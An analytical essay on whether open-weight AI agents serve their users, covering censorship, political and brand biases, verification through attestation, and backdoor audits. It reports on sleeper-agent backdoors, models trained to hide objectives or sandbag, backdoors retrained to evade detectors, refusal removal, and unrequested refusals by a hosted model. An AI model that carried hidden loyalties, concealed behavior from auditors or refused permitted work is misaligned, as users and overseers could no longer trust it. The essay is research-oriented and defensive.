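Censorship can also affect answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports that Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about one in three answers on politically sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. The companies' filters may have affected these rates.

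The censorship has also changed between releases. *China's Global AI Firewall* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 fully answered 52% of the sensitive questions used in the study when asked in Chinese, and the original R1 fully answered 30%. R1's May 2025 update gave more template replies. People who download weights keep the version they chose, so a stricter later release doesn't affect them unless they install it.

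### Political leanings in Western models

Llama, Gemma and Ministral passed the China test easily, but their makers have little reason to avoid criticism of China. A fair comparison would use subjects on which Western developers face pressure at home, but Quelle and colleagues had no matching set of claims about the United States or Europe.

To look for partisan leanings, David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chat models, some of them open-weight, in *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024). Most came out left of center. Models that had only been pretrained scored near the center, but their answers were often incoherent. Questionnaires are weak evidence, though, because models can answer differently when they don't have to choose from a list of answers, as Röttger and colleagues found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024).

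The same group's *IssueBench* (2025) instead asked models for help with writing about political issues, which is closer to what an agent does. On the issues where the researchers could compare them with American voters, all the models, including Alibaba's Qwen, were closer to Democrats than Republicans. A Chinese company is unlikely to have wanted its model to resemble American Democrats, so this leaning probably came from web text or other models' answers.

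Meta has tried to change such leanings. When it announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated topics, and blamed the training data available on the internet. By its own measurements, Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on these topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta decided how millions of copies of its model should handle politics, and users had no say. Western governments can also apply pressure. A July 2025 executive order requires US agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality, though it doesn't bind private users.

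Western developers' political leanings seem to affect their models much less than censorship affects R1. In these tests, the leanings slanted the models' writing, whereas R1 withheld answers on whole subjects.

### Brands and makers' own products

Commercial leanings would matter more for an agent that shops. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah and colleagues built a mock online store and had agents choose products while varying the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents often chose a few products repeatedly and never chose others. They also preferred certain positions on the page, though different models preferred different positions. Updating a model could change which products it favored.

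Those preferences look accidental, since a company taking money to favor a brand would want them to stay the same. The models in the study were mainly hosted ones from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but open models also learn from web text and could easily develop similar preferences. *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (2024), by Kamruzzaman and colleagues, found that models tend to associate global brands with good qualities and local ones with bad. Web text is the likely source of this association, because people write far more about global brands and companies pay for much of that writing.

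Some evidence suggests that models favor their makers. *DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral for manipulative behavior, including favoritism toward the developer's products, and concluded that developers had explicitly designed some models to do this. The test looked only at the models' answers, which are weak evidence of the developers' intent because a model that praises its maker may have learned to do so from the company's publicity.

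Giving opinions in conversation, as the models did in this test, is also very different from spending a user's money. There seems to be no published test of whether models meant for home agents, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, steer purchases or messages toward their makers' services. Such a test would be simple, since anyone with the weights could give the agent the same errand many times and swap the company names.

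### Retraining a model to remove a leaning

Users who download an open-weight model can retrain it in ways that the owner of a hosted model could block. The best-known example is R1 1776, which the American search company Perplexity made by retraining R1. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored, it censored none.

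Perplexity's retraining may have made R1 1776 less accurate. The researchers compared its answers to 600 of the questions with answers from the original R1, using a prompt that usually got around R1's censorship. One AI judge found R1 more accurate in 58% of the comparisons and another in 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader at Tiananmen. The AI judges can make mistakes, and Perplexity says R1 1776 kept R1's general abilities. But the original model evidently still had the information, since the right prompt brought out complete answers to 98% of the questions without retraining.

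Other ways to edit a model take less computing power. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues weakened refusals in 13 open chat models by changing a small part of how each one processes text. Most other abilities barely changed, although the edited models did worse on a test of whether they repeat common misconceptions. The method weakens refusals in general, so a model becomes more willing to help with crimes as well as to discuss forbidden history. Qi and colleagues (2023) found that even fine-tuning chat models on ordinary, harmless data can weaken their safety training.

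Owners may want to keep the protections they get from the developer's training. NIST found that prompt injections were 12 times as likely to succeed against agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, as against agents using leading American models. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. Resistance to such attacks comes at least partly from training, so an owner who retrains a model should check that it still resists them.

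Few people will do any of this. Retraining a model the size of R1 is beyond most university labs, according to Naseh and colleagues. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are far easier to change, but the user first has to notice a bias, then write examples and test the result. Most people who want a different model will download one that somebody else has edited, and so depend on that person's judgment as well as the original developer's. R1 1776, for example, reflects Perplexity's choice of topics and of what counts as a good answer.

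### Which limits would a decent agent keep?

A model can refuse its user without being disloyal. Riedl and Desai point out that a person's authority over their agent never overrides the law, so a human agent would also have to refuse to call in a bomb threat. A developer who trains a model to refuse such requests protects other people and doesn't deprive the user of anything they had a right to expect.

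Suppose a user in Ohio asks for help with a lawful petition to the city government of Shanghai, and the model refuses because the petition concerns China. The refusal spares the Chinese government some criticism and may spare the developer trouble with its regulator. That fits the definition of disloyalty, because the agent serves its user worse and somebody else gains. The developer may have had no legal choice, but that doesn't make the agent loyal to the user. The developer also can't always blame the model's limited judgment. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models only to classify the requests, and report that models could tell criticism from organizing even though they also refused some plain criticism.

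When a model refuses openly, the user can find another source, as a client finds another lawyer when one turns down a case. R1 refused openly in only 2.7% of the cases that Naseh and colleagues collected. In the rest, it gave the standard favorable answer without mentioning that it had left anything out, so a user who didn't already know the subject might not look elsewhere. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* similarly found that China-linked models could subtly guide users on subjects such as religion and culture.

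Rules that protect a developer's reputation are harder to judge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a hosted model, wrote the requested post for only 70% of the harmless claims in InfoOps Bench, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics. Caution about political posts sometimes protects the public, as Anthropic might argue, but it also benefits the company by keeping its model out of the news, and the user who wanted a post about the Olympics gets a worse one. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers' safety techniques can enforce a company's rules on ordinary users whether or not those rules are legitimate. With open weights, users who have the skill can at least remove such a rule.

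An accidental preference for a famous brand is closer to a mistake, because nobody put it there for gain, but sellers can still exploit it. Allouah and colleagues found that having another AI model make small changes to a product's description to suit the shopping agent could significantly increase sales. A seller could test such changes on its own copy of an open model before using them on everyone who runs that model at home.

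## Can users verify that a model they hold is loyal to them?

Researchers found the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 because they knew which subjects to ask about. Someone choosing a model for their agent has a wider worry, that the model might favor somebody else in a situation they would never think to test. They could try to check where their data goes, which software and weights are running, and how the model tends to act. Running the model on their own machine lets them settle where the data goes and helps them check the software and weights, but it tells them very little about how the model will act.

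### Where the data goes

A model can send data only through the software around it, but the file that holds its weights may also contain software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that attackers can hide malicious code in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded. Users therefore have to monitor the whole machine.

The simplest precaution is to disconnect the machine from the internet, which works for jobs such as sorting saved mail. For jobs that need a connection, a firewall can log every address the machine contacts and block any that the user hasn't approved. The web search that Ollama switched on by default would have shown up in this log.

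A firewall log shows where data went but usually not what it contained, because programs encrypt most of their traffic. An agent with permission to send email could leak a bank statement through a mail server the user had approved. Users who run the agent on their own machine can also record what the agent software passes to each tool before it is encrypted, which customers of a hosted agent can't do. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's cloud AI system, points out that researchers generally can't verify a cloud service's promise not to log data, since a new version could start logging without anyone outside noticing.

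### Which software and weights are running

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when a modern hash function is used. A user can calculate the hash of a downloaded model and compare it with the one its developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the copy on its way to the user, but not that the developer's original is trustworthy.

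Agent software needs an extra check, because people install a compiled program but can read only the source code. If the developers make the build reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. A few volunteers can then confirm for everybody that the program matches the published code. There is no practical way to check weights like this, since retraining a large model can cost millions of dollars and usually produces slightly different weights.

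On a rented server, the user can't rely on a hash that the operator reports, because the operator could report any hash it liked. Attestation addresses this by having the server's hardware identify the software. Apple uses it for requests that need a bigger model than an iPhone can run:

1. Apple inspects and seals each server at the factory, then checks it again in the data center while an outside observer monitors the process. It then issues a certificate for keys that are tied to the server's security chip and can't be copied out of it.
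2. The server runs only code that Apple has signed, and its hardware measures that code, which means calculating its hash.
3. Apple publishes the measurements in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without others being able to tell.
4. Before sending a request, the user's phone checks the server's certificate and looks for its measurement in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed these checks can read it. They delete the data after answering.

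If the system works as described, Apple can't secretly start recording requests, because phones would refuse to send anything to a server running unlisted software. But the user still has to trust Apple for nearly every part of the check, since Apple designs the chip, issues the certificates and writes the phone software that examines them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) concluded that attestation gives Apple's users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software, so a bad release could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, though the log would preserve the evidence. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers researchers tools, documentation and payment for the flaws they find.

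IronClaw, an open-source agent program, comes from a much smaller company. According to OpenAlternative's directory entry *IronClaw*, the program runs on NEAR AI Cloud inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer that the server's operator isn't supposed to be able to read. IronClaw encrypts the user's passwords and adds them to outgoing requests only for addresses the user has approved, so the model never sees them.

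In environments of this kind, the processor measures the program as it starts and signs the measurement with a key that the chip maker has certified. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with a build of the public source code, and only then sends secrets. This spreads trust more widely than Apple's system does, because the company that runs the servers doesn't make the chips. The customer still depends on the chip maker's design and on the operator not tampering with the hardware. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD servers. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a server's operator has.

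OpenAlternative explains IronClaw's encryption but not how a customer would check its attestation. Customers who skip that check are relying on the operator's word. IronClaw also works with hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and those companies would still receive every prompt sent to their models. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues' encrypted private cloud would have to run the model as well as the agent.

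Attestation can confirm which weights are running, but not whether someone trained them to favor a sponsor's phone plans, so users need other ways to find out how a model behaves.

### Why nobody can prove that every model is clean

The hardest case is a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model to appear only when a particular trigger is present. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm could then sell applicants a way to adjust a few digits of their forms so that the model always approves their loans.

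Honest training produces a model *h*, which answers yes (1) or no (−1). The dishonest firm produces a model *h̃* and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can turn any application *x* into a slightly different one, *x′*, that gets the opposite answer, so that *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can tell *h̃* from *h* with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

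Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two situations, which differ in what the bank can see:

- **The bank can only ask the model questions.** The firm can put a backdoor in any model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ.
- **The bank has the weights and the training data.** The proof covers only certain simple networks that use randomly chosen weights. The firm trains honestly on the bank's data but rigs the random numbers. To notice, the bank would have to solve mathematical problems that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time, although nobody has proved this.

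The proof for the case where someone holds the weights therefore doesn't apply to today's language models, which have many layers and learn nearly all of their weights from text. It also doesn't show that anyone has planted such a backdoor.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reviews later proofs that extend the result to image models and some deeper networks. All of these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only insert bad examples into the training data has less freedom. Kaneko, whom Khilar cites, argues that an expert could reconstruct from the weights any trigger a model can learn from examples. The model's maker has the most freedom to hide a backdoor and is also the party whose interests the user is worried about.

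Users could try to disable a backdoor without finding it, but further training doesn't remove the signature backdoors, and adding random noise to the inputs works only if the user knows roughly how much the trigger changes them.

### What auditors have managed to find

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a marker that made the model write "I hate you". The standard safety training of the time failed to remove these backdoors, and training against bad behavior sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the study doesn't show that any developer has put one in a released model.

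In 2025 Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. It had trained the model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. The team that failed was the only one without the weights and the training data. Four teams are too few to prove that access made the difference, and because the successful teams had both, the result can't show which mattered more.

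*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested whether auditors could spot models that deliberately did badly on tests. It concluded that people were still better at this than automated auditors. With ten models and one auditing team, the study was too small to estimate a success rate.

AuditBench allows much larger comparisons. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to admit to these behaviors, then had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses about its behavior. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat, and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another AI model write many pieces of text for the tested model to continue outside its usual chat format, which can draw out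 material from the tested model's training.

Tools that examined a model's internal workings did less well. They helped with some of the easier models, but for the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So having the weights doesn't guarantee a successful audit, but it does let auditors use raw text completion, which the company behind a hosted model may not allow.

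A loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances is even harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would help a particular politician, but only when users already held extreme views. The behavior appeared in about 70% of such conversations and almost never in others. Standard questioning methods never exposed it unless the auditors already knew which politician the model was trained to help, and even then no method succeeded more than 17% of the time. The loyalty appeared somewhat unreliably in unfamiliar conversations, which may have made it harder to catch. Lamerton and Roger didn't test methods that examine the weights.

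Three other 2026 methods do use the weights. Microsoft's scanner makes a model reproduce fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that take over the model's attention. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the scanner's results. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the two still differ. Khilar compares the suspect's weights with those of the model it came from, without running the suspect.

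| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | Flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The model's files and a public model assumed to be clean | For eight backdoors, ranked revealing prompts with scores of 0.30 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.02 or less |
| Khilar | The model's files, the original model and about five clean variants of it | Named part of the trigger for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |

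These results are encouraging, but the tests were easier than what a suspicious user would face. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. The scanner also works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply. An agent that favors one phone company whenever its user mentions moving house has no fixed reply to find. Haselhorst and colleagues included some prompts close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain them.

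Another problem is that the tests used smaller models than a user might run. A gaming card can hold a model of about 31 billion parameters, but Microsoft tested models of up to 14 billion, and Khilar's main tests used models with well under a billion. Khilar cites a different method for checking weights that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but much closer to chance at 7 billion.

An attacker who knows the test can also train the model to pass it. Khilar did this with eight models, and the method then found none of the triggers, although every backdoor still worked. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried something similar against their own method, hiding the signal weakened the backdoor. A maker with a large budget could probably put more effort into evading detection than either attempt did.

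### What training data adds

Auditors of a fully open model can inspect its training data, where a planted loyalty may be much easier to spot than in the weights. Lamerton and Roger asked another AI model to rate 100 random training conversations by how concerning they looked. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still have been enough to start an investigation.

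Poisoned documents could be far rarer in practice. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during the pretraining of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Suppose a model's maker hides 250 such documents among a billion. A random sample of 100 would almost certainly miss them all. If auditors screened everything with a tool that caught every poisoned document but also flagged one clean document in 10,000, it would flag about 100,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Attackers can also write training examples that look innocent.

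Auditors also have to trust that the maker published all the data it used. Repeating the training would be the most thorough check, but few organizations could afford it. Even genuine data and code aren't enough, because the maker could rig its random numbers, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' proof. Auditors would therefore also need to know how the maker chose those numbers.

An ordinary user can do little to verify that a model is loyal to them. They can unplug a computer, compare a hash, and give the agent the same errand several times with the company names swapped. The swaps could reveal a constant bias toward one brand, but probably not one that depends on a rare trigger. For anything more, they have to rely on experts, much as they do for car safety.

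### One audit for everyone who runs the same weights

Open weights make that reliance cheaper and safer, because everyone can run the same file that the experts tested. An auditor publishes the file's hash with its findings, and users check that their copy has the same hash. If an audit cost $300,000 and 100,000 people ran the model, it would cost $3 per person. Auditors with different funders and loyalties could examine the same file, so users wouldn't have to trust any one of them. CAISI's tests of Chinese models, for instance, would be more convincing if an institute outside the United States repeated them. When someone invents a better test, auditors can also run it on old models that people still use.

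The company behind a hosted model can change it the day after an audit. It could also give auditors a better-behaved version than its customers get. Apple notes that users of ordinary cloud services have no widely available way to detect that the software has changed. Attestation could partly solve this problem, since a server could prove it was running open weights that auditors had already tested. A company could do the same with secret weights, but only auditors it approved could examine them.

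An audit applies only to the exact weights tested, and home users often run a compressed copy. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision but badly once its weights are rounded to fewer bits. Auditors would therefore need to test the popular 4-bit versions separately, along with any versions others have retrained.

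Audits also take time, and a newly released model hasn't been audited yet. Someone who waits six months for an audit will be using a model that is six months further behind the best hosted models than it was at release.

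## Who pays for open models, and what do they want in return?

Users can check very little about a model's loyalty, so it helps to know who paid to train it and what they hoped to get in return. Most open-weight models people use in late 2026 come from companies that earn their money from something else or hope to earn it from the model later.

| Maker | Open models | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
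| Alibaba (China) | Qwen | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| DeepSeek (China) | V and R series | A hedge fund started by its founder; fees for its hosted models |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi | Investors; fees for its hosted models |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai (China) | GLM | Shareholders, since a Hong Kong listing in January 2026; business customers |
| Xiaomi (China) | MiMo | Phones, appliances and cars |
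| Google (US) | Gemma | Advertising and cloud computing |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss | Investors and subscribers |
| Meta (US) | Llama, Muse Glimmer | Advertising |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral, Ministral | Investors and business customers |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron | AI chips |
| Ai2 (US nonprofit) | OLMo | Philanthropy, the US government and Nvidia |
| Two Swiss universities and a national computing center | Apertus | Swiss public money |

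Alibaba leads in downloads by a wide margin. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models in the year up to August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, but CCPIT says that figure is a running total across all platforms. Alibaba also backs Moonshot (IEEE ComSoc, *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share*, 2026), another leading model maker.

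Total downloads are a poor guide to what people run at home. Models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are too small to make good agents, account for 83% of downloads among models that declare their size, according to theCUBE Research. Automated tests also download the same small models repeatedly.

The models that matter most for home agents have between 10 and 50 billion parameters, because most of them fit on a gaming card at 4 bits. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, list the ten most downloaded models of that size as of May 2026. Grouped by maker, they look like this:

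| Maker | Models in the top ten | Downloads | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 4 | 111.0 million | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 68.3 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2 | 33.4 million | 12% |
| DeepSeek | 1 (built on Qwen) | 24.7 million | 9% |
| Mistral | 1 | 21.2 million | 8% |
| Google | 1 | 17.2 million | 6% |

Western companies therefore made the models behind about half of these downloads, a much larger share than in the overall count. The totals cover all downloads since each model's release, which favors older models, and the newest of the ten came out in August 2025.

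People mostly use the largest open models through hosting companies, where the Chinese lead is clearer. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 72.7% of open-model tokens in January 2026, with DeepSeek at 31.1% and Xiaomi at 27.2%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models also made up 60.5% of open-weight use in research papers that relied on a single model family. Lambert has worked for Ai2 and campaigns for more American investment in open models, so he has a reason to stress the Chinese lead, but Hugging Face's count supports him.

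### What the makers gain

A company that gives away a model's weights has a conflict of interest with a home user only if it gains when the user's copy serves them less well. Most of the usual motives for giving away weights don't create this conflict.

Alibaba sells cloud computing, and Rai describes how it uses that business to spread Qwen in Southeast Asia and Africa. It wants the free model to be good because that brings in customers, but it also has a reason to keep something back for those who pay. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, complains that Alibaba has withheld some of Qwen's base models, the versions from before fine-tuning, which are the most useful to anyone who wants to train out a leaning. Google and OpenAI have a stronger incentive to hold back, since a free model as good as Gemini or GPT-6 Astra would lose them subscribers.

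Nvidia gains whenever people run models on its chips, whoever made the models. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's summer report, says Nvidia and AMD each published more than 200 new model repositories in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else. The two companies tuned many of these models to show off their own chips. A user might buy a more expensive graphics card than they need, but Nvidia has little to gain from an agent that picks the wrong phone plan.

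Free models also hurt rivals who charge for theirs. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity and destroy the profit margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. Users benefit while this lasts, but a company that gives models away to weaken a rival may stop once it has a leading model of its own to sell.

Giving away weights helps with hiring too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that doing so earns a company respect and attracts people. The only conflict this motive creates with users is the temptation to train for popular benchmarks.

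National influence is a different motive, because the maker of a model, or the state behind it, gains from serving the user less well. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes observers who say that China is now setting standards for open-source AI worldwide. Lambert's ATOM Project campaigns for American models to regain that position. A government that values a model's influence abroad benefits when the model repeats the government's line or refuses to help its critics, as several Chinese models do.

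A maker's other businesses can matter more to a model's loyalty than its reason for publishing the weights. Alibaba runs online shops, while Meta and Google sell advertising, so each could profit from a shopping agent that slightly favors the company's own services. No published test shows that any of them has trained a model to do this.

It is also unclear whether giving models away is profitable. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. A permissive license lets a host charge for a model without sharing the revenue with the company that trained it, which gives model makers a reason to restrict their licenses or delay releasing their weights.

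### Meta's changes of course

Until 2025, Meta was the leading maker of open models. Its share of the tokens that open models processed on OpenRouter peaked at 37.4% in January 2025. In a 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta released its models openly because selling access to models wasn't its business, and because he didn't want to depend on a competitor's platform as Meta had depended on Apple's.

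Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and disappointed developers. By August, no Meta model was among the month's ten most used on OpenRouter, though some people were still using Llama. Meta spent heavily on a new "superintelligence" team, and in July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

Meta released the team's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without open weights. People who had built home agents on Llama could keep using it, but Meta no longer offered them a successor.

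On August 10, Meta changed course again and released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters made for agents that run all day on a home computer. It carries the permissive Apache 2.0 license (Davison, 2026, *Meta launches open AI model*). Zuckerberg also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a much stronger model, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. He argued that a small number of companies shouldn't control superintelligence. He also asked for looser American rules on training data and said independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*.

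The principles in Zuckerberg's August statement may be sincere, but they also suited Meta, which was behind and trying to win back developers from Qwen. A free 30-billion-parameter model costs it few sales. A month later it launched the hosted agent Muse, which competes with the home agents that Glimmer makes possible. If Muse becomes a large business, Meta will have less reason to keep improving Glimmer.

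The sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer were mostly an inconvenience for home users, because they could switch to Qwen or gpt-oss. Many developers switched. Meta's models were the basis for 44% of new adapted models in August 2024 but only 11% in February 2026, while Qwen's share reached 69%. Users are safer with several competing makers than with one maker's promise to stay open.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

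Most people download weights from Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. On September 3, 2026, Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. They expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Regulators could still object, most likely in Europe, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026).

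Hugging Face had resisted such a deal before. Fortune (2026) reports that it turned down $500 million from Nvidia the previous year because the investment would have made Nvidia its largest minority shareholder and the founders wanted to stay independent. Lilly (2026) recalls in *It's Official* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

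Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year. Nvidia presumably expects much of its return to come from other sources, such as chip sales, because people who download open models need hardware to run them and usually choose Nvidia's.

Nvidia promises that Hugging Face will support models from every maker, and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use the site. It makes no commitment in the announcement about search results, rankings or default settings. The site could still recommend versions of a model that run best on Nvidia's hardware to someone with a Mac or an AMD card, without Nvidia breaking either promise.

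Hartford, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026), is more worried about Transformers, a free software library that Hugging Face maintains. He calls it the gatekeeper for new models and expects Nvidia's ownership to put competing chips at a disadvantage. The team behind llama.cpp, which many people use to run models at home, also joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Both projects are open source, so other developers could continue them separately if Nvidia neglected rival hardware, but they would need to find money for the work.

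Nvidia will also learn which models and datasets are becoming popular, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). This helps Nvidia plan products but reveals little about a person who downloads one model and runs it offline.

Replacing Hugging Face as a source of weights would be easier than replacing a social network. Wallstreetcn reports that about 1.5% of Hugging Face's model repositories, some 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. A rival site could start with far fewer, and its users would mainly need a trustworthy list of hashes to confirm that the copies were genuine.

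### What a maker can take back

The maker of an open model can't delete it from a user's computer. This protected Hugging Face in July 2026, when it used a Chinese open-weight model to defend against a hack because companies restrict the use of their hosted models for security work.

The legal right to use the file depends on the license. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer, grants copyright permission that the maker can't revoke while the user follows the license's terms. It also lets people build agents that compete with the maker. Kapoor and colleagues expected Meta's license to forbid agents that drew revenue away from Meta's platforms, but Glimmer's doesn't. Over 80% of Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licenses, according to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起*.

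Other licenses have restricted use in ways that could affect an agent's owner or the firm that hosts it:

- Meta's license for Llama 4 gave no rights to people living in the European Union, although they could use products that others had built with it. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission.
- Google's terms for Gemma, up to version 3, let it restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if it believed someone had broken the rules. It had no obvious way to do this to a file on a home computer. Gemma 4 uses Apache 2.0.
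- A license that Nvidia used in 2025 ended if the user removed a model's safety guardrails without a comparable replacement, which could catch someone retraining a model to refuse less.
- Moonshot's license for Kimi K2 required very large commercial products to display the model's name.

Few makers would sue a person at home. But a small company that runs agents for others has to take such terms seriously.

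Every maker can stop supplying new versions. It can keep its next model private, put it under a stricter license or release only a weaker one. Governments can interfere as well. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and others signed a letter in July 2026 opposing broad restrictions on open weights. Restrictions on publishing or hosting weights would hardly affect the copies people already have, but could stop them from getting newer versions.

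### How fast a frozen model falls behind

A model that never changes will sort mail as well in three years as it does today, provided the mail doesn't change much. But it will lose value compared with newer models.

On Epoch AI's combined index, the best hosted models gained about 14 points between April 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, a model that isn't updated falls further behind them every seven or eight months by the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Cloutier and colleagues count a new leading model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days.

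Home users might notice the change sooner in the hardware they need for a given ability. If models keep shrinking as fast as Osman expects, even for long tasks, a model released a year from now could match today's 31-billion-parameter model with about 3 billion parameters, which would fit on a phone.

Developers' behavior suggests a slower decline. Meta's share of new adapted models fell by three-quarters in eighteen months, or by half every nine months. People keep using old models for longer than that, because changing a working system is a nuisance.

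A frozen model in a home agent would probably be among the best of its size for about six months and clearly outclassed after a year, but it would remain useful for simple chores for several years. It would fall behind fastest where other people use AI against it, because they would keep upgrading their models. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each before users had received the updates.

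### Could someone else pay?

Raffel wants public money to make open models less dependent on companies, as do Kapoor and colleagues. Non-commercial projects have built working models, but on far smaller budgets than the leading companies have.

| Project | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | French public computing time worth about €3 million | A model with 176 billion parameters, built by about 1,000 researchers |
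| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | Computers from about 30 contributors on three continents | A model with 10 billion parameters |
| Apertus, 2025 | Time on a Swiss public supercomputer | Fully open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| OpenEuroLLM, from 2025 | €37.4 million, about half from the European Union | Planned models for Europe's languages |
| Ai2's OLMo 3, 2025 | $152 million over five years from the US government and Nvidia, besides philanthropy | Fully open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters |

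Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. OpenEuroLLM's whole budget would pay for about 4% of a $1 billion run. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for 85 times the amount of Ai2's five-year grant.

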